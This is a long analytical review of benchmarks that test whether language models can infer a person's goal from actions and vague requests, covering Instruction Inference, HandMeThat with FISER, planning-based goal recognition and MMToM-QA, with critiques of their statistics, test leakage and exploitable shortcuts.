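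The revised paper also sorts the scenarios by how obstructed the grid is. With the worked examples, GPT-4o identified the goal in nine of the ten moderately obstructed scenarios and seven of the eight highly obstructed ones. With the walkthroughs, it identified the goal in four of the ten and five of the eight. Saad and colleagues conclude that the prompt and the ambiguity of the instruction matter more than the layout, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups of eight and ten scenarios.

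### Is this as good as people?

Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed comparably to the participants when given worked examples. GPT-4o's intent accuracy was 85%, which was not significantly different from the participants' 80.4% (p = 0.82).

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that two scores are equal, especially with only 20 scenarios. A score of 17 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 95%, so on a larger set of similar scenarios, GPT-4o might score anywhere from about 16 points below the participants to 15 points above them.

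This test has little power to detect differences. With the walkthroughs, DeepSeek-R1 scored 60%, about 20 points below people, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). To demonstrate equality, the researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then test enough scenarios to rule out a larger one. Estimating a score of around 80% to within 10 points takes about 60 scenarios, and to within 5 points about 250.

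People and models also worked from different information. The participants had the two walkthroughs, while the models that matched their performance had seven worked examples and the extra rules. With the walkthroughs alone, all three models scored at least 20 points below people on intent accuracy. That is the fairer comparison of how well people and models infer goals from the same material, though it may slightly disadvantage the models, since the examples also show how full an answer the annotators want.

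Finally, eight of the 20 instructions are clear, so an agent that handled these and no others would score 40%. Clear instructions can still require some thought about the goal, for instance when several keys are the right colour but one is better placed. But including them makes the score a weaker measure of how well an agent copes with ambiguity.

### Test scenarios among the worked examples

Four of the seven worked examples repeat the instructions from test scenarios 9, 13, 14 and 18 word for word. The example that matches scenario 14 seems to have the same scene too. The principal heads for a blue key without mentioning it, and one of the two red keys is behind a blue door. The example then gives the coordinates of the key to collect and of the two gems the principal might want. The paper doesn't mention leaving these scenarios out when calculating scores.

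GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 appear to have solved all four scenarios with this prompt. Without those four, both would still do fairly well, with GPT-4o identifying the goal in 13 of the other 16 scenarios (81%) and DeepSeek-R1 in 12 (75%).

The evidence that worked examples improve goal inference is affected more. For GPT-4o, the published statistics imply that the stronger prompt corrected eight scenarios and spoiled one, which gives the reported p-value of 0.039. The paper says scenario 9 ("Can you unlock this red door?") was among those corrected. Leaving it out raises the p-value to 0.07, which is no longer significant. The paper describes four scenarios in which the worked examples fixed a mistake, and three of them are among the four that the prompt repeats.

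The examples may also help a model by suggesting a shortcut. In all seven, the gem is behind two doors of different colours, so a model could learn to look for a gem behind two doors and make sure that the principal gets both keys. This would work in scenarios 9, 14 and 18, and with a small adjustment in scenario 1, where both doors are red, even if the model paid little attention to what the principal was doing. A few scenarios in which the gem is behind only one door would help to expose the shortcut, since a model using it might bring a key that nobody needs.

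### Calling every instruction unclear

The models also had to label each instruction as clear or unclear. Saad and colleagues report excellent recall for the unclear ones and take this as evidence that the models can recognise such instructions. Precision was lower because the models labelled many clear instructions as unclear. With the walkthroughs, GPT-4o had a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.60.

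Anyone can get exactly these numbers by answering "unclear" every time. Twelve of the 20 instructions are unclear, so this strategy catches all twelve and is right in 12 cases out of 20. The published scores are enough to work out how many instructions each model labelled correctly:

| | Unclear instructions recognised (of 12) | Clear instructions recognised (of 8) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unclear" | 12 | 0 | 0.60 |
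| GPT-4o, walkthroughs | 12 | 0 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, examples | 12 | 3 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1, walkthroughs | 11 | 0 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1, examples | 11 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3-27B, walkthroughs | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-3-27B, examples | 10 | 3 | 0.65 |

With the walkthroughs, none of the three models recognised any of the clear instructions, and two did worse than the constant answer. The worked examples helped somewhat, but they also label two of the instructions that reappear in the test "clear", so GPT-4o's improvement from zero to three could be mostly copying.

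The boundary between clear and unclear instructions is hard to define. The researchers label "Can you pass me the red keys?" as clear in one walkthrough, though they had earlier classified it as incomplete because it doesn't specify how many keys. They also label "Can you help me unlock the blue door there?" as clear in a worked example but call it unclear when discussing the participants' mistakes. A model that labels too many instructions as unclear may therefore be applying a stricter standard than the person who wrote the answer key.

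### An earlier study without the walk

That earlier classification comes from *Gricean Norms*, in which Saad and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 25 of the CLIPS grids with 55 instructions. Of the instructions, 20 were clear, 13 ambiguous, 11 invalid, 6 irrelevant and 5 incomplete. The prompt contained the grid and the instruction but had no place for the principal's movements, so the agent had no other evidence for working out what an ambiguous instruction meant. This helps explain why it was supposed to ask for clarification in those cases.

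One version of the prompt explained Grice's maxims and had GPT-4 identify which ones the instruction broke before responding. The other version left this out. Both included 14 solved examples. GPT-4 chose 95% of the correct actions with the maxims and 75% without them, and its answers were also much shorter with them. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). For example, when the principal asked for "the red keys" and there were two red doors in a row, GPT-4 brought two keys with the maxims but only one without them.

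The later paper's longer discussion of that grid reveals a mistake in the better answer. GPT-4 explained that the principal needed two red keys to reach a particular gem, but that gem is behind two blue doors. The red doors lead to two other gems, so GPT-4 brought the right keys but misidentified the goal. The first author, who scored all the answers alone, gave this one full marks for both relevance and clarity. This is a good reason to score the goal separately from the actions and to have two people do the scoring, as the researchers did next.

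*Gricean Norms* also reports that GPT-4 was poor at spatial reasoning and finding short routes, and that it sometimes proposed actions that didn't fit the grid. The researchers had it describe its actions in ordinary language instead of listing moves, but this helped only partly. As with GPT-4V, a low score on these grids may reflect trouble reading the map rather than inferring the goal.

### What the walk contributes

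The earlier study had no walk and the later one always has one, but comparing them would not show how much the walk helps because they also used different models, prompts, instructions and scores. Every Instruction Inference scenario includes both the walk and the instruction, so the researchers never tested either without the other.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did this with CLIPS, on the grid problems from which Saad and colleagues took theirs. CLIPS did much better with the words alone than with the movements alone. If the same is true of the 20 scenarios, a language model could ignore the walk and still get a respectable score. In Scenario 1, for example, the words alone are enough. To find out how common such scenarios are, someone could rerun the test with the walk deleted from the prompt. If the scores barely changed, either the models were not using the principal's behaviour or the scenarios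 didn't require it. Pairs of scenarios in which the same instruction calls for different help would be a more demanding check.

CLIPS's posteriors could be used to identify the scenarios where the walk changes which goal is most probable. A correct answer from a language model would be most informative in those scenarios.

### A small public test with old models

The grids were public before Saad and colleagues used them. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues keep the original problems in an open code repository, together with the principal's recorded actions and utterances, so they could have been in a language model's training data. Any such exposure probably didn't help much with Instruction Inference, because Saad and colleagues wrote new instructions and presented the grids in another format. However, they have also put their own dataset and results online, so newer models might have been trained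 on the test itself.

Saad and colleagues acknowledge that a few participants seem to have misunderstood the task, which may have lowered the human scores. They also note that the study covers only three models and one game, and that each participant saw only half of the scenarios. They would like to see other layouts, objects and rules for cooperation tested. In an earlier version of the paper, they also listed the size of the dataset as a limitation, but in the revision they instead argue for small, carefully designed datasets.

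A small set of scenarios is practical for people to complete, and annotators can read every answer closely enough to notice when one gets the keys right but the gem wrong, which nobody would do with thousands of automatically generated grids. But each scenario in a small set has to rule something out, and some of these can be solved without the walk, while others have their answers in the prompt. Twenty scenarios could be enough to show that a model makes a certain kind of mistake, but they are too few to show that it performs as well as people.

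DeepSeek-R1's scores are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers limited each output to 512 *tokens*, the word fragments that language models read and write. The longer worked examples run to about 300 words, with coordinates in nearly every sentence, so an answer in the same style could use most of the limit. As a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 also writes out a long train of thought before it answers. The paper doesn't report whether the limit applied to this reasoning or how many answers it cut short. DeepSeek-R1 could hardly have reached 80% if the limit had regularly stopped it before the answer, but the limit may have lowered its score by a few points.

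Nobody seems to have rerun the test with models from 2026. The models tested are now well behind the best available, so their scores are poor evidence of how a current model would perform. The closest thing to an update is o3's result on similar two-player grids, which suggests that later models are much better at naming the goal, though not necessarily at choosing how to help.

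## HandMeThat: underspecified requests in a simulated household

Instruction Inference has only 20 scenarios because people had to write them and read every answer. *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) describes a program that generates such scenarios by the thousand. The agent reads about a simulated house, watches the principal do part of a chore and then receives a short request. In the paper's opening example, the principal takes fruit out of the refrigerator, puts it on the countertop and says, "Can you hand me that one on the table please?" The right object is the knife, because the principal is about to slice the fruit.

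The program sets the goal, so it can score any response without human judges. But all its principals share the same habits, so an agent can do well by learning those habits instead of working out what a particular principal wants.

### How the program makes an episode

The program first fills the house with about 230 objects. It puts each in a plausible place, so fruit might go on the table or in the refrigerator, and gives it random properties such as being red or dusty.

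It then picks a goal derived from BEHAVIOR-100, a collection of household activities that people described in detail. Wan and colleagues condensed these activities into 69 templates, such as "put all the paper products of one kind into a box." Filling in the templates with particular kinds of object gives more than 300,000 goals.

A planner generates a plan for the principal to reach the goal, with an average length of 25 steps. The program cuts the plan off at a random point, and the steps before the cut become the trajectory.

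At the cut, the principal chooses a subgoal for the agent. This is a description, such as "bring me a book from the sofa," and any object that fits it will do. The program chooses among possible subgoals with the probability

P(subgoal) ∝ exp(3 × steps saved − 1.5 × cost of description)

The number of steps saved is an average over all objects that fit the description. Each extra step saved makes a subgoal about 20 times as likely, and each extra unit of description makes it about a fifth as likely. The principal therefore tends to ask for help that saves many steps and to specify little about the object.

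Finally, the program turns the subgoal into a request, which may leave out some or all of the description. At the extreme, the principal just says, "Bring me that."

### Which words to leave out

To choose the words, the program uses the rational speech act model, of which CLIPS contains a simplified relative. The model starts with a literal listener, L₀, who considers only whether the words *u* fit a possible meaning *m*:

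L₀(m | u) ∝ fit(u, m) × P(m)

Here fit(u, m) is 1 if the words are true of the meaning and 0 if they are not, and P(m) is the probability of the meaning before anyone speaks. A speaker then prefers words that would lead this listener to the right meaning without costing much effort:

S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(2 × [log L₀(m | u) − cost(u)])

The next listener knows that the speaker chooses words in this way, and reasons backwards:

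L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

A second speaker can plan for L₁, a second listener can interpret that speaker, and so on. HandMeThat runs ten rounds and samples the request from the tenth speaker's probabilities.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*. There are books all over a room, including one on the sofa, and the only coat is also on the sofa. The principal could use either a book or the coat, and says, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The listener can infer that the principal probably wants the book, because mentioning the sofa distinguishes it from the other books, while "the coat" would have been enough to identify the coat.

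To put invented numbers on this, suppose there is one book on the sofa and one on a shelf, and that the principal is equally likely to want either book or the coat. There are four possible requests, and each descriptive element costs 1. The first speaker would choose among them as follows:

| Request | Cost | If the principal wants the sofa book | If the principal wants the coat |
|---|---|---|---|
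| "that from the sofa" | 1 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| "the book" | 1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| "the book on the sofa" | 2 | 0.21 | 0 |
| "the coat" | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

A principal who wants the coat can choose between two requests of equal cost. "The coat" would make the literal listener certain, while "that from the sofa" would leave the book and the coat at 0.5 each. Halving the listener's confidence makes a request a quarter as likely, so the principal says "the coat" with probability 0.80 and "that from the sofa" with probability 0.20. When L₁ hears "that from the sofa," it assigns the book a probability of 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.20), or 0.66. A second round raises this to 0.87, and ten rounds bring it to nearly 1.

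This result depends on the cost assigned to each word. In HandMeThat's cost table, a location costs 1 and the exact name of an object costs 3. With these costs and the same four requests, "that from the sofa" is the easy choice whichever object the principal wants, and the probability of the book stays near 0.52 even after ten rounds. Allowing a vaguer word such as "clothing", which costs 2, would restore some of the difference. Wan and colleagues say that constants like these describe one speaker's habits. An agent that expects a less lazy speaker could reason correctly and still reach a different answer.

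The listener model is also flawed. The program calculates P(m) using the principal's true goal, so the principal speaks as if the agent already knew that goal. The actual agent has to infer it, and some requests leave out too much information for that. Wan and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but say that with so many goals, modeling an uncertain listener would take too much computation.

### Four levels of difficulty

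Wan and colleagues sort the episodes into four levels by comparing sets of outcomes. If the principal is asking for an object, these are effectively sets of objects:

- A(u) contains the objects that fit the words.
- A(G) contains the objects that would help with the goal.
- A(r) contains the objects that fit the most probable meaning according to the rational speech act model.
- A(m) contains the objects the principal would accept.

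| Level | Definition | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A(m) = A(u) | the words |
| 2 | A(m) = A(u) ∩ A(G) | the words and the goal |
| 3 | A(m) = A(r) | the words, the goal and pragmatic inference |
| 4 | A(m) is only part of A(r) | information it doesn't have |

"The coat" is a Level 1 request if there is only one coat. "That from the sofa" is at Level 2 if the principal is boxing books and the sofa holds one book and a hat, because only the book would help. The same request is at Level 3 if the book and the coat would both help, as in the worked example. At Level 4, a principal packing a picnic might need one more piece of fruit and prefer an apple, but the agent has no evidence of that preference. Asking could resolve the ambiguity, and the simulator can answer questions, but the experiments didn't let the agent ask any.

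The levels are meant to separate the agent's abilities. At every level, an agent has to read the scene, find the object and carry it, but it has to infer the goal only from Level 2 upwards. If it scores 90% on Level 1 and 60% on Level 2, the 30-point drop should measure its difficulty with goal inference. The drop from Level 2 to Level 3 should measure its difficulty with pragmatic inference, and the drop from Level 3 to Level 4 should show the effect of the missing information.

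Subtracting scores between levels works only if the levels are otherwise alike, and they aren't. Wan and colleagues didn't balance the goals across levels in the second version of the dataset, and they note that many Level 2 episodes have relatively simple goals. Their Seq2Seq model, a neural network trained to imitate solved episodes, scored 30.4% on Level 1 and 31.2% on Level 2 when it could see only the objects at its own location. Subtraction would imply that having to infer the goal made the task slightly easier. When the model could see the whole house, it scored 12.8% on Level 3 and 14.8% on Level 4, where the evidence is supposed to be insufficient. The number of objects left to guess among may also differ between levels, which would change how often a guess succeeds.

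A more direct method is to tell the agent the goal and see how much it improves. Wan and colleagues trained a version of Seq2Seq that received the true goal as a logical formula. With the whole house visible, this version scored 34.8% on Level 2, compared with 28.8% without the goal, and 24.4% on Level 3, compared with 12.8%. It still failed about two thirds of Level 2 episodes, so most of its failures at that level probably had little to do with inferring the goal.

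### The second version

Many of the original 10,000 episodes were unsolvable. For example, an agent might know that the principal wants fruit and a drink for a picnic, but if the principal has handled only fruit so far, the agent can't tell whether the drink should be milk or juice.

For the second version, Wan and colleagues changed the rule for cutting plans so that the principal's earlier actions would indicate what they want next. The team kept only requests to bring something and 25 goal templates, all of which involve moving objects without slicing, cleaning or heating them. They also generated far more episodes (116,146).

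24 of the 25 templates require every object of some kind to be put in a particular place. The paper's opening example with the fruit and the knife could no longer occur, because no slicing takes place.

### Inferring the request before acting

Wan and colleagues (2024) used the second version to test a method called FISER (Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning). An agent using FISER first decides which object the principal wants and then plans how to fetch it. In an extended form of the method, the agent begins by identifying the part of the goal the principal needs help with, such as getting all the books into a box.

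They applied the method to GPT-4 Turbo through prompts. They also trained a Transformer, the type of neural network that large language models use, on HandMeThat episodes. It has about 5 million parameters, far fewer than any large language model has. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the principal got the right object, with the whole house visible and one attempt allowed.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
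|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Same-category rule | 100 | 64 | 39 | 29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | 72 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with goal list and example | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with both, object first | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
| Transformer, straight to actions | 78 | 55 | 36 | 38 |
| Transformer, object first | 89 | 74 | 52 | 43 |
| Transformer, part of goal, then object | 72 | 74 | 52 | 51 |

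Asking GPT-4 Turbo to infer the object first raises its score by a worthwhile 11 points on Level 2, 5 on Level 3 and 8 on Level 4. These gains are measured against a prompt that, like the FISER prompt, lists the 25 goals, includes a solved example and reminds the model to open closed containers. On Level 2, GPT-4 Turbo scores 16% with the plain prompt and 36% with the FISER prompt, but this comparison is less fair because the plain prompt lacks those additions.

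The Transformer improved by 19 points on Level 2 with FISER, but the FISER version also had more information to learn from. It was trained to predict the correct object as well as the actions, while the version that predicted actions directly learned only from the actions.

### How many people took part

The human scores are less reliable than the others. Wan and colleagues collected 25 human episodes per level for the first version. They don't say how many they collected for the second, but it can't be 25 per level, because 30% of 25 isn't a whole number.

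All the human scores for the second version are multiples of ten, and they are the same whether or not the participants could see the whole house. There may have been as few as ten episodes per level. With ten episodes, the 40% on Level 3 would be four successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. The Transformer's 52% is well inside that range, so we can't conclude from the table that it is better than people at Level 3.

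### More of the same

The same-category rule, from the original HandMeThat paper, selects an object that fits the request and belongs to a category the principal has already handled. For example, if the principal has put a book in a box and then asks for "that from the sofa," the rule selects a book from the sofa.

The program that applies this rule receives the true state of the house and the logical form of the request, and a built-in planner does the fetching. Its 100% score on Level 1 therefore does not measure goal inference. On the other levels, the program only has to choose the object, and this simple rule came within a point of the human scores on Levels 3 and 4.

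On Level 2, the rule scored 28% in the first version and 64% in the second, while people scored 80% in both. Wan and colleagues had changed the episodes so that the principal's actions would indicate the next object, and they seem to have done this mostly by making it the same kind of object as the last one. The narrower set of goals probably also helped the rule, since someone putting all the books in a box will usually want another book.

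The trained Transformer could have learned this regularity and subtler ones. A comparison that Wan and colleagues made for another purpose provides some evidence. They took first-version episodes with the same kinds of goals and requests as the second version, and tested the Transformer that infers the object first. It still scored 90% on Level 1, but its score fell from 74% to 63% on Level 2 and from 52% to 28% on Level 3. Part of the fall must come from episodes that nobody could solve. But a model that relied on the second version's way of cutting plans would also do worse on these episodes, and the scores can't separate the two explanations.

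Level 4 raises the same suspicion. An agent that has found the right goal and made every pragmatic inference still has several objects to choose from, so to do better than chance it has to know what these principals tend to prefer. The extended Transformer may have reached 51% by learning these preferences, as Wan and colleagues suggest, but it is hard to tell how much was luck without knowing how many objects were left in each episode.

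### Radishes for soup

GPT-4 Turbo had the opposite problem. In one episode, it concluded that the principal was preparing soup and fetched a radish, because some soups contain radish. Wan and colleagues counted this as an incorrect intention because no goal in the dataset treats radish as a soup ingredient, though the guess would be reasonable in a real kitchen.

The mistake is harder to excuse here because the prompt listed all 25 goals, and none involves cooking. The plain prompt didn't include that list, so a low score with it partly reflects the model's expectations about ordinary households, which don't hold in the simulated one.

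The solved example in the longer prompts nearly reveals the same-category rule. In it, the principal puts a document in a box and asks for "the dusty one," and the correct response is to bring a dusty document. The FISER version also includes an explanation that the principal has been handling documents and so probably wants another. Even with this help, GPT-4 Turbo scored 36% on Level 2, well below the 64% achieved by following the rule.

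Some of the model's failures did not come from sensible guesses. In the conference version of the paper (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), planning errors, such as looking for an object in the wrong place, account for 36% of the failures on Level 2, and incorrect intentions, like the radish, for 31%. Another 23% are redundant actions, in which the model brought something that was already where the principal wanted it. An agent that hands back a book the principal has just put away has clearly misunderstood what the principal is doing.

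Wan and colleagues also removed irrelevant objects from the scene. With only relevant objects left, GPT-4 Turbo still succeeded less than 85% of the time, and its score fell sharply as irrelevant objects were added back. The added objects make the description harder to read, but some can also be ruled out only by someone who knows the goal. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the fall comes from poor goal inference.

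### Results from 2026

In October 2026, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues reported results in *CEMIR vs. FISER* for models newer than GPT-4 Turbo: GPT-5, two smaller versions of it, and a small open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. They used FISER prompts with two solved examples and ran each of 400 episodes three times.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81 | 18 | 8 | 7 |
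| GPT-5-mini | 77 | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 63 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 22 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

On Level 2, GPT-5 scored half as high as GPT-4 Turbo did with FISER. Differences between the two tests could explain the gap, since it seems unlikely that the newer model is that much worse at inferring goals.

The most important difference is probably the mix of goals. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues chose four episodes for every combination of goal template and level, so each template counts equally. In the full dataset, simple goals are overrepresented on Level 2. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of episodes with simple goals and 10% of the rest. It will score 35% if half the episodes have simple goals, but only 20% if a fifth do. A reader who sees only the average can't tell that only the mix of goals has changed.

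The scoring may also be stricter than in the original simulator, which checks only whether the agent has accomplished the subgoal. Several objects may satisfy that subgoal. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues count a success when the model identifies "the ground-truth target object." If that means one particular object, an agent that brings a different but equally suitable book would fail.

To help the models, the same study added a written description and a generated picture for each of the principal's actions, but this made no significant difference for any model at any level. The descriptions and pictures came from the episode's text, so they gave the models no new evidence about what the principal wanted.

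On Level 1, scores range from 22% for the smallest model to 81% for GPT-5, while on Level 3 they all lie between 4% and 8%. The larger models are better at following clear requests, but that advantage helped them very little with this speaker's unclear ones. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and later ones may do better.

### Expectations as part of understanding

Dependence on learned habits is not enough reason to dismiss a high score. CLIPS could reasonably start by treating its four gems as equally likely goals, but in a real household some goals are far more common than others, and a good helper takes this into account. Wan and colleagues point out that people tend to group similar things when they tidy up, so the same-category rule partly reflects how real people behave.

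In earlier work on helpers, this kind of learning is part of the task. In an experiment from *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015), a Helper has to learn the structure of a Worker's jobs in a simulated warehouse, then use that knowledge to bring the Worker an item for the job in progress. A person who has worked with someone for years anticipates requests in much the same way, and we would normally say they understand their colleague better than a newcomer does.

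The objection is a good one, so the Transformer's score can't simply be dismissed. But an agent should revise its expectations about what people want when their behaviour suggests something else. If the principal puts fruit on a chopping board and asks for "that one," an agent with a model of the goal can switch from fruit to a knife, while one following the same-category rule will bring more fruit. The second version of HandMeThat contains too few such cases to distinguish the two agents.

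The agent's expectations should also help when the goal is new. Wan and colleagues split the episodes into training and test sets at random, so a trained model has usually practised the same types of goal that it meets in the test. Holding a few types out of training, such as the slicing goals they dropped from the second version, would show whether the model had learned something about people or only about these 25 chores.

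## Inferring goals from actions without an instruction

In HandMeThat, the agent has to interpret a trajectory and a vague request together, so a wrong answer could come from misreading either one. In other tests there is no request, and the agent only has to infer which goal best explains what someone has been doing. An agent needs this ability to work out which red key the principal means based on where the principal walks, although the movements alone carried very little information on the CLIPS grids.

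Researchers in AI planning call this task *goal recognition*. A recogniser gets the rules of a small world, its starting state, a list of candidate goals and some of the actions someone took, and must pick the goal. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave such problems to four language models. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contained no solved examples.

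### Four small worlds

The problems come from four planning domains:

- Blocks World, where the goal is a tower of lettered blocks, with about 20 candidate goals per problem
- Campus, which has short plans and only two candidates
- Driverlog, where drivers and trucks deliver packages, with about seven candidates
- Dock-Worker Robots, also with about seven candidates, where a full plan takes about 52 actions

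The researchers showed the models 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or all of the actions. They drew these at random from the whole plan and kept them in order, so even a 10% sample can include the last action, which a helper watching someone in the middle of a job cannot have seen.

Each model scored every candidate goal and named the one with the top score, or several if they tied. An answer counts as accurate if the true goal is among those named, so naming more goals raises the chance of being accurate. *Precision* corrects for this by dividing the credit for a right answer by the number of goals named, so a right answer that names four goals gets a quarter of a point. Random guessing gets the same average precision however many goals are named: about 5% in Blocks World, 50% in Campus and 14% in the other two.

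For comparison, the researchers ran a classical recogniser that counts *landmarks*, the steps needed to reach a goal by any route. For example, anyone who wants a gem behind a red door has to get that door unlocked. The recogniser picks the goal for which the observed actions include the largest share of landmarks. An older method, from Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner, is closer to inverse planning because it uses a planner to check whether the actions fit a least-cost plan for each goal. Counting landmarks is faster but ignores action costs.

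The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with 10% of the actions and then with all of them.

| | Blocks World | Campus | Driverlog | Dock-Worker Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44 → 100 | 87 → 100 | 45 → 100 | 38 → 93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63 → 99 | 93 → 87 | 65 → 100 | 74 → 93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53 → 77 | 93 → 100 | 44 → 96 | 25 → 54 |
| GPT-4o | 44 → 41 | 100 → 100 | 45 → 46 | 36 → 25 |
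| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0 → 23 | 80 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 68 |

Given 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS, a small open model from OpenAI, was more accurate than landmark counting in every domain. But it named 4.9 goals on average, against 1.3 for landmark counting, and its overall precision was lower (28% against 39%). Given all the actions, GPT-OSS had higher precision than landmark counting (94% against 89%).

GPT-4o's perfect score in Campus is weak evidence that it can infer goals, because with 10% of the actions visible it named an average of 1.9 of the two possible goals. Gusmão and colleagues instead suggest that general knowledge is enough in such a simple domain. They also conclude from GPT-4o's flat accuracy in the other domains that it doesn't use additional evidence, which I think goes too far. As more actions became visible, the average number of goals it named across all four domains fell from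 4.1 to 1.8, but it included the right one equally often, so its precision doubled from 16% to 32%. Dropping goals at random would have cut its accuracy by more than half. In Dock-Worker Robots, though, its precision with every action visible was 13%, no better than guessing.

Qwen often returned nothing usable, so its scores say little about goal inference.

GPT-OSS did much better than GPT-5.4, which is surprising because GPT-5.4 is a far more capable model. One likely reason is that GPT-OSS wrote between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens per problem, most of them presumably reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,200, not many more than GPT-4o. The prompt asks for the scores before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand has to give its scores without having worked through the problem. The ranking may reflect how much the models reasoned more than how well they can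 reason.

When every action is visible, a model can score well without inferring what anyone wants. The completed plan has reached the goal, so the model only has to track the effects of the actions accurately and check which candidate goal is now true. GPT-OSS's explanations describe much the same procedure for partial plans, in which it counts how many of each candidate goal's facts hold after the observed actions. This works well at the end of a plan, but earlier the model can mistake a temporary arrangement for the goal.

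### Which tower?

Two of the Blocks World problems start from the same arrangement. Block R is on P, D is on A, A is on C, and O, E and W stand alone on the table.

In one of them, GPT-5.4 saw three actions: the builder lifts A off C, picks up P and puts P on A. This sequence is impossible because the builder is still holding A when it picks up P. Some actions are missing, and nothing in the prompt indicates that this can happen. GPT-OSS once responded to such a gap by giving all 21 candidates the same score, and Qwen once declared the sequence impossible and stopped. GPT-5.4 correctly chose the only candidate that has P on A, a tower with P on top, A in the middle and W at the bottom.

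In the other problem, the input showed the builder putting O on W and then lifting R off P. Four candidate goals include O on W, including the true goal. GPT-5.4 identified these four but again chose the P–A–W tower, because lifting R leaves P clear. That tower needs A on W, so the builder would have to take O off again, which GPT-5.4 mentioned in its explanation. Two of the four candidates have R on O and O on W, so lifting R would be the next move toward either of them.

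GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake in a problem where it saw every action. The builder puts U on T and C on U, which completes one of the candidate towers. GPT-5.4 chose a taller tower, C–U–R–T, on the grounds that the builder was partway through it. But R belongs between U and T, so the builder would first have to take apart what it had just built.

In both mistakes, the chosen goal shares features with the observed actions, but some of those actions would be wasted effort if that were the goal. Inverse planning would have rated the goal less likely for this reason. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but both mistakes look more like the result of matching features than of comparing how much effort each plan takes.

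### Familiar names

A model may also do well in Blocks World because its training data included many block-stacking problems. Gusmão and colleagues didn't rename the blocks and actions to test this, but others have done so for planning, where the model is given the goal and has to find the actions.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) replaced every name in a set of planning problems with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro then solved 231 of 360 problems instead of 245, GPT-5 solved 152 instead of 205, and the older GPT-4.1 solved none instead of 20. In a smaller experiment in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), renaming lowered a language model's rate of valid block-stacking plans from 67.5% to 40%. Familiar names therefore help, but they made little difference to the strongest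 model in these experiments.

This doesn't settle the matter for goal recognition, because Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, while inverse planning depends on knowing which plans are short. A model that can always find some way to build a tower may still fail to detect that a builder is taking unnecessary steps.

### Cupcakes and wine glasses

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests goal inference in a more familiar setting. It consists of 134 videos of a simulated person looking for things in an apartment, and 600 two-choice questions, half about beliefs and half about goals. A text with each video describes the rooms and the person's actions.

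In one example, Emily walks into the kitchen, passes a wine glass on a table, opens and closes a cabinet, and heads for another. According to the text, there is a cupcake in the microwave. The question is whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. The cupcake is more likely, because she could have picked up the glass when she passed it.

There are four kinds of goal question, with 75 of each:

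- *True belief*: the person walks towards a container that holds one of the two objects, having already ignored the other.
- *False belief*: the person walks towards a container that holds one of the objects, but the question says they don't think it is there. The other object is the likelier goal.
- *Updated belief*: the person opens a container and closes it without taking anything, so the goal is probably not in it.
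- *Future actions*: the likelier goal is further along the person's path.

People answered 88.5% of the goal questions correctly with both video and text, and 74% with the text alone. GPT-4, given only the text, got 34%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It got two of the 75 updated-belief questions right (2.7%). Jin and colleagues suspect that it assumed the person wanted something from the container they had just opened.

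A score that far below chance shows a consistent bias, here toward associating people with whatever is close to their hands. A model with the opposite bias would answer all of these questions correctly, because the object in the container is always the wrong answer. A high score on this question type alone is therefore weak evidence of goal inference.

Newer models have improved unevenly. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, report that GPT-5.4 answered 98% of the belief questions correctly when asked directly, but only 49.7% of the goal questions. The goal score could reflect guessing, or it could average question types that the model usually gets right with others that it usually gets wrong.

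### Dividing the work between a model and a program

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, divide the inference into smaller jobs. Their method, LAIP, works as follows:

1. The language model lists possible goals or preferences, and each gets a starting probability.
2. Before each move, the language model takes the preferences one at a time. It estimates how likely a person with that preference would be to choose each available action, given what they can see.
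3. The person acts, and a program uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each preference.
4. These posteriors become the starting probabilities for the next move.

In the main experiment, a person looks for lunch. The Chinese restaurant is visible from the start, but the person can't tell whether the Japanese one is open until they get closer. They walk past the Chinese restaurant, find the Japanese one closed, turn back and eat Chinese food. They apparently like Japanese food best and Chinese food second best.

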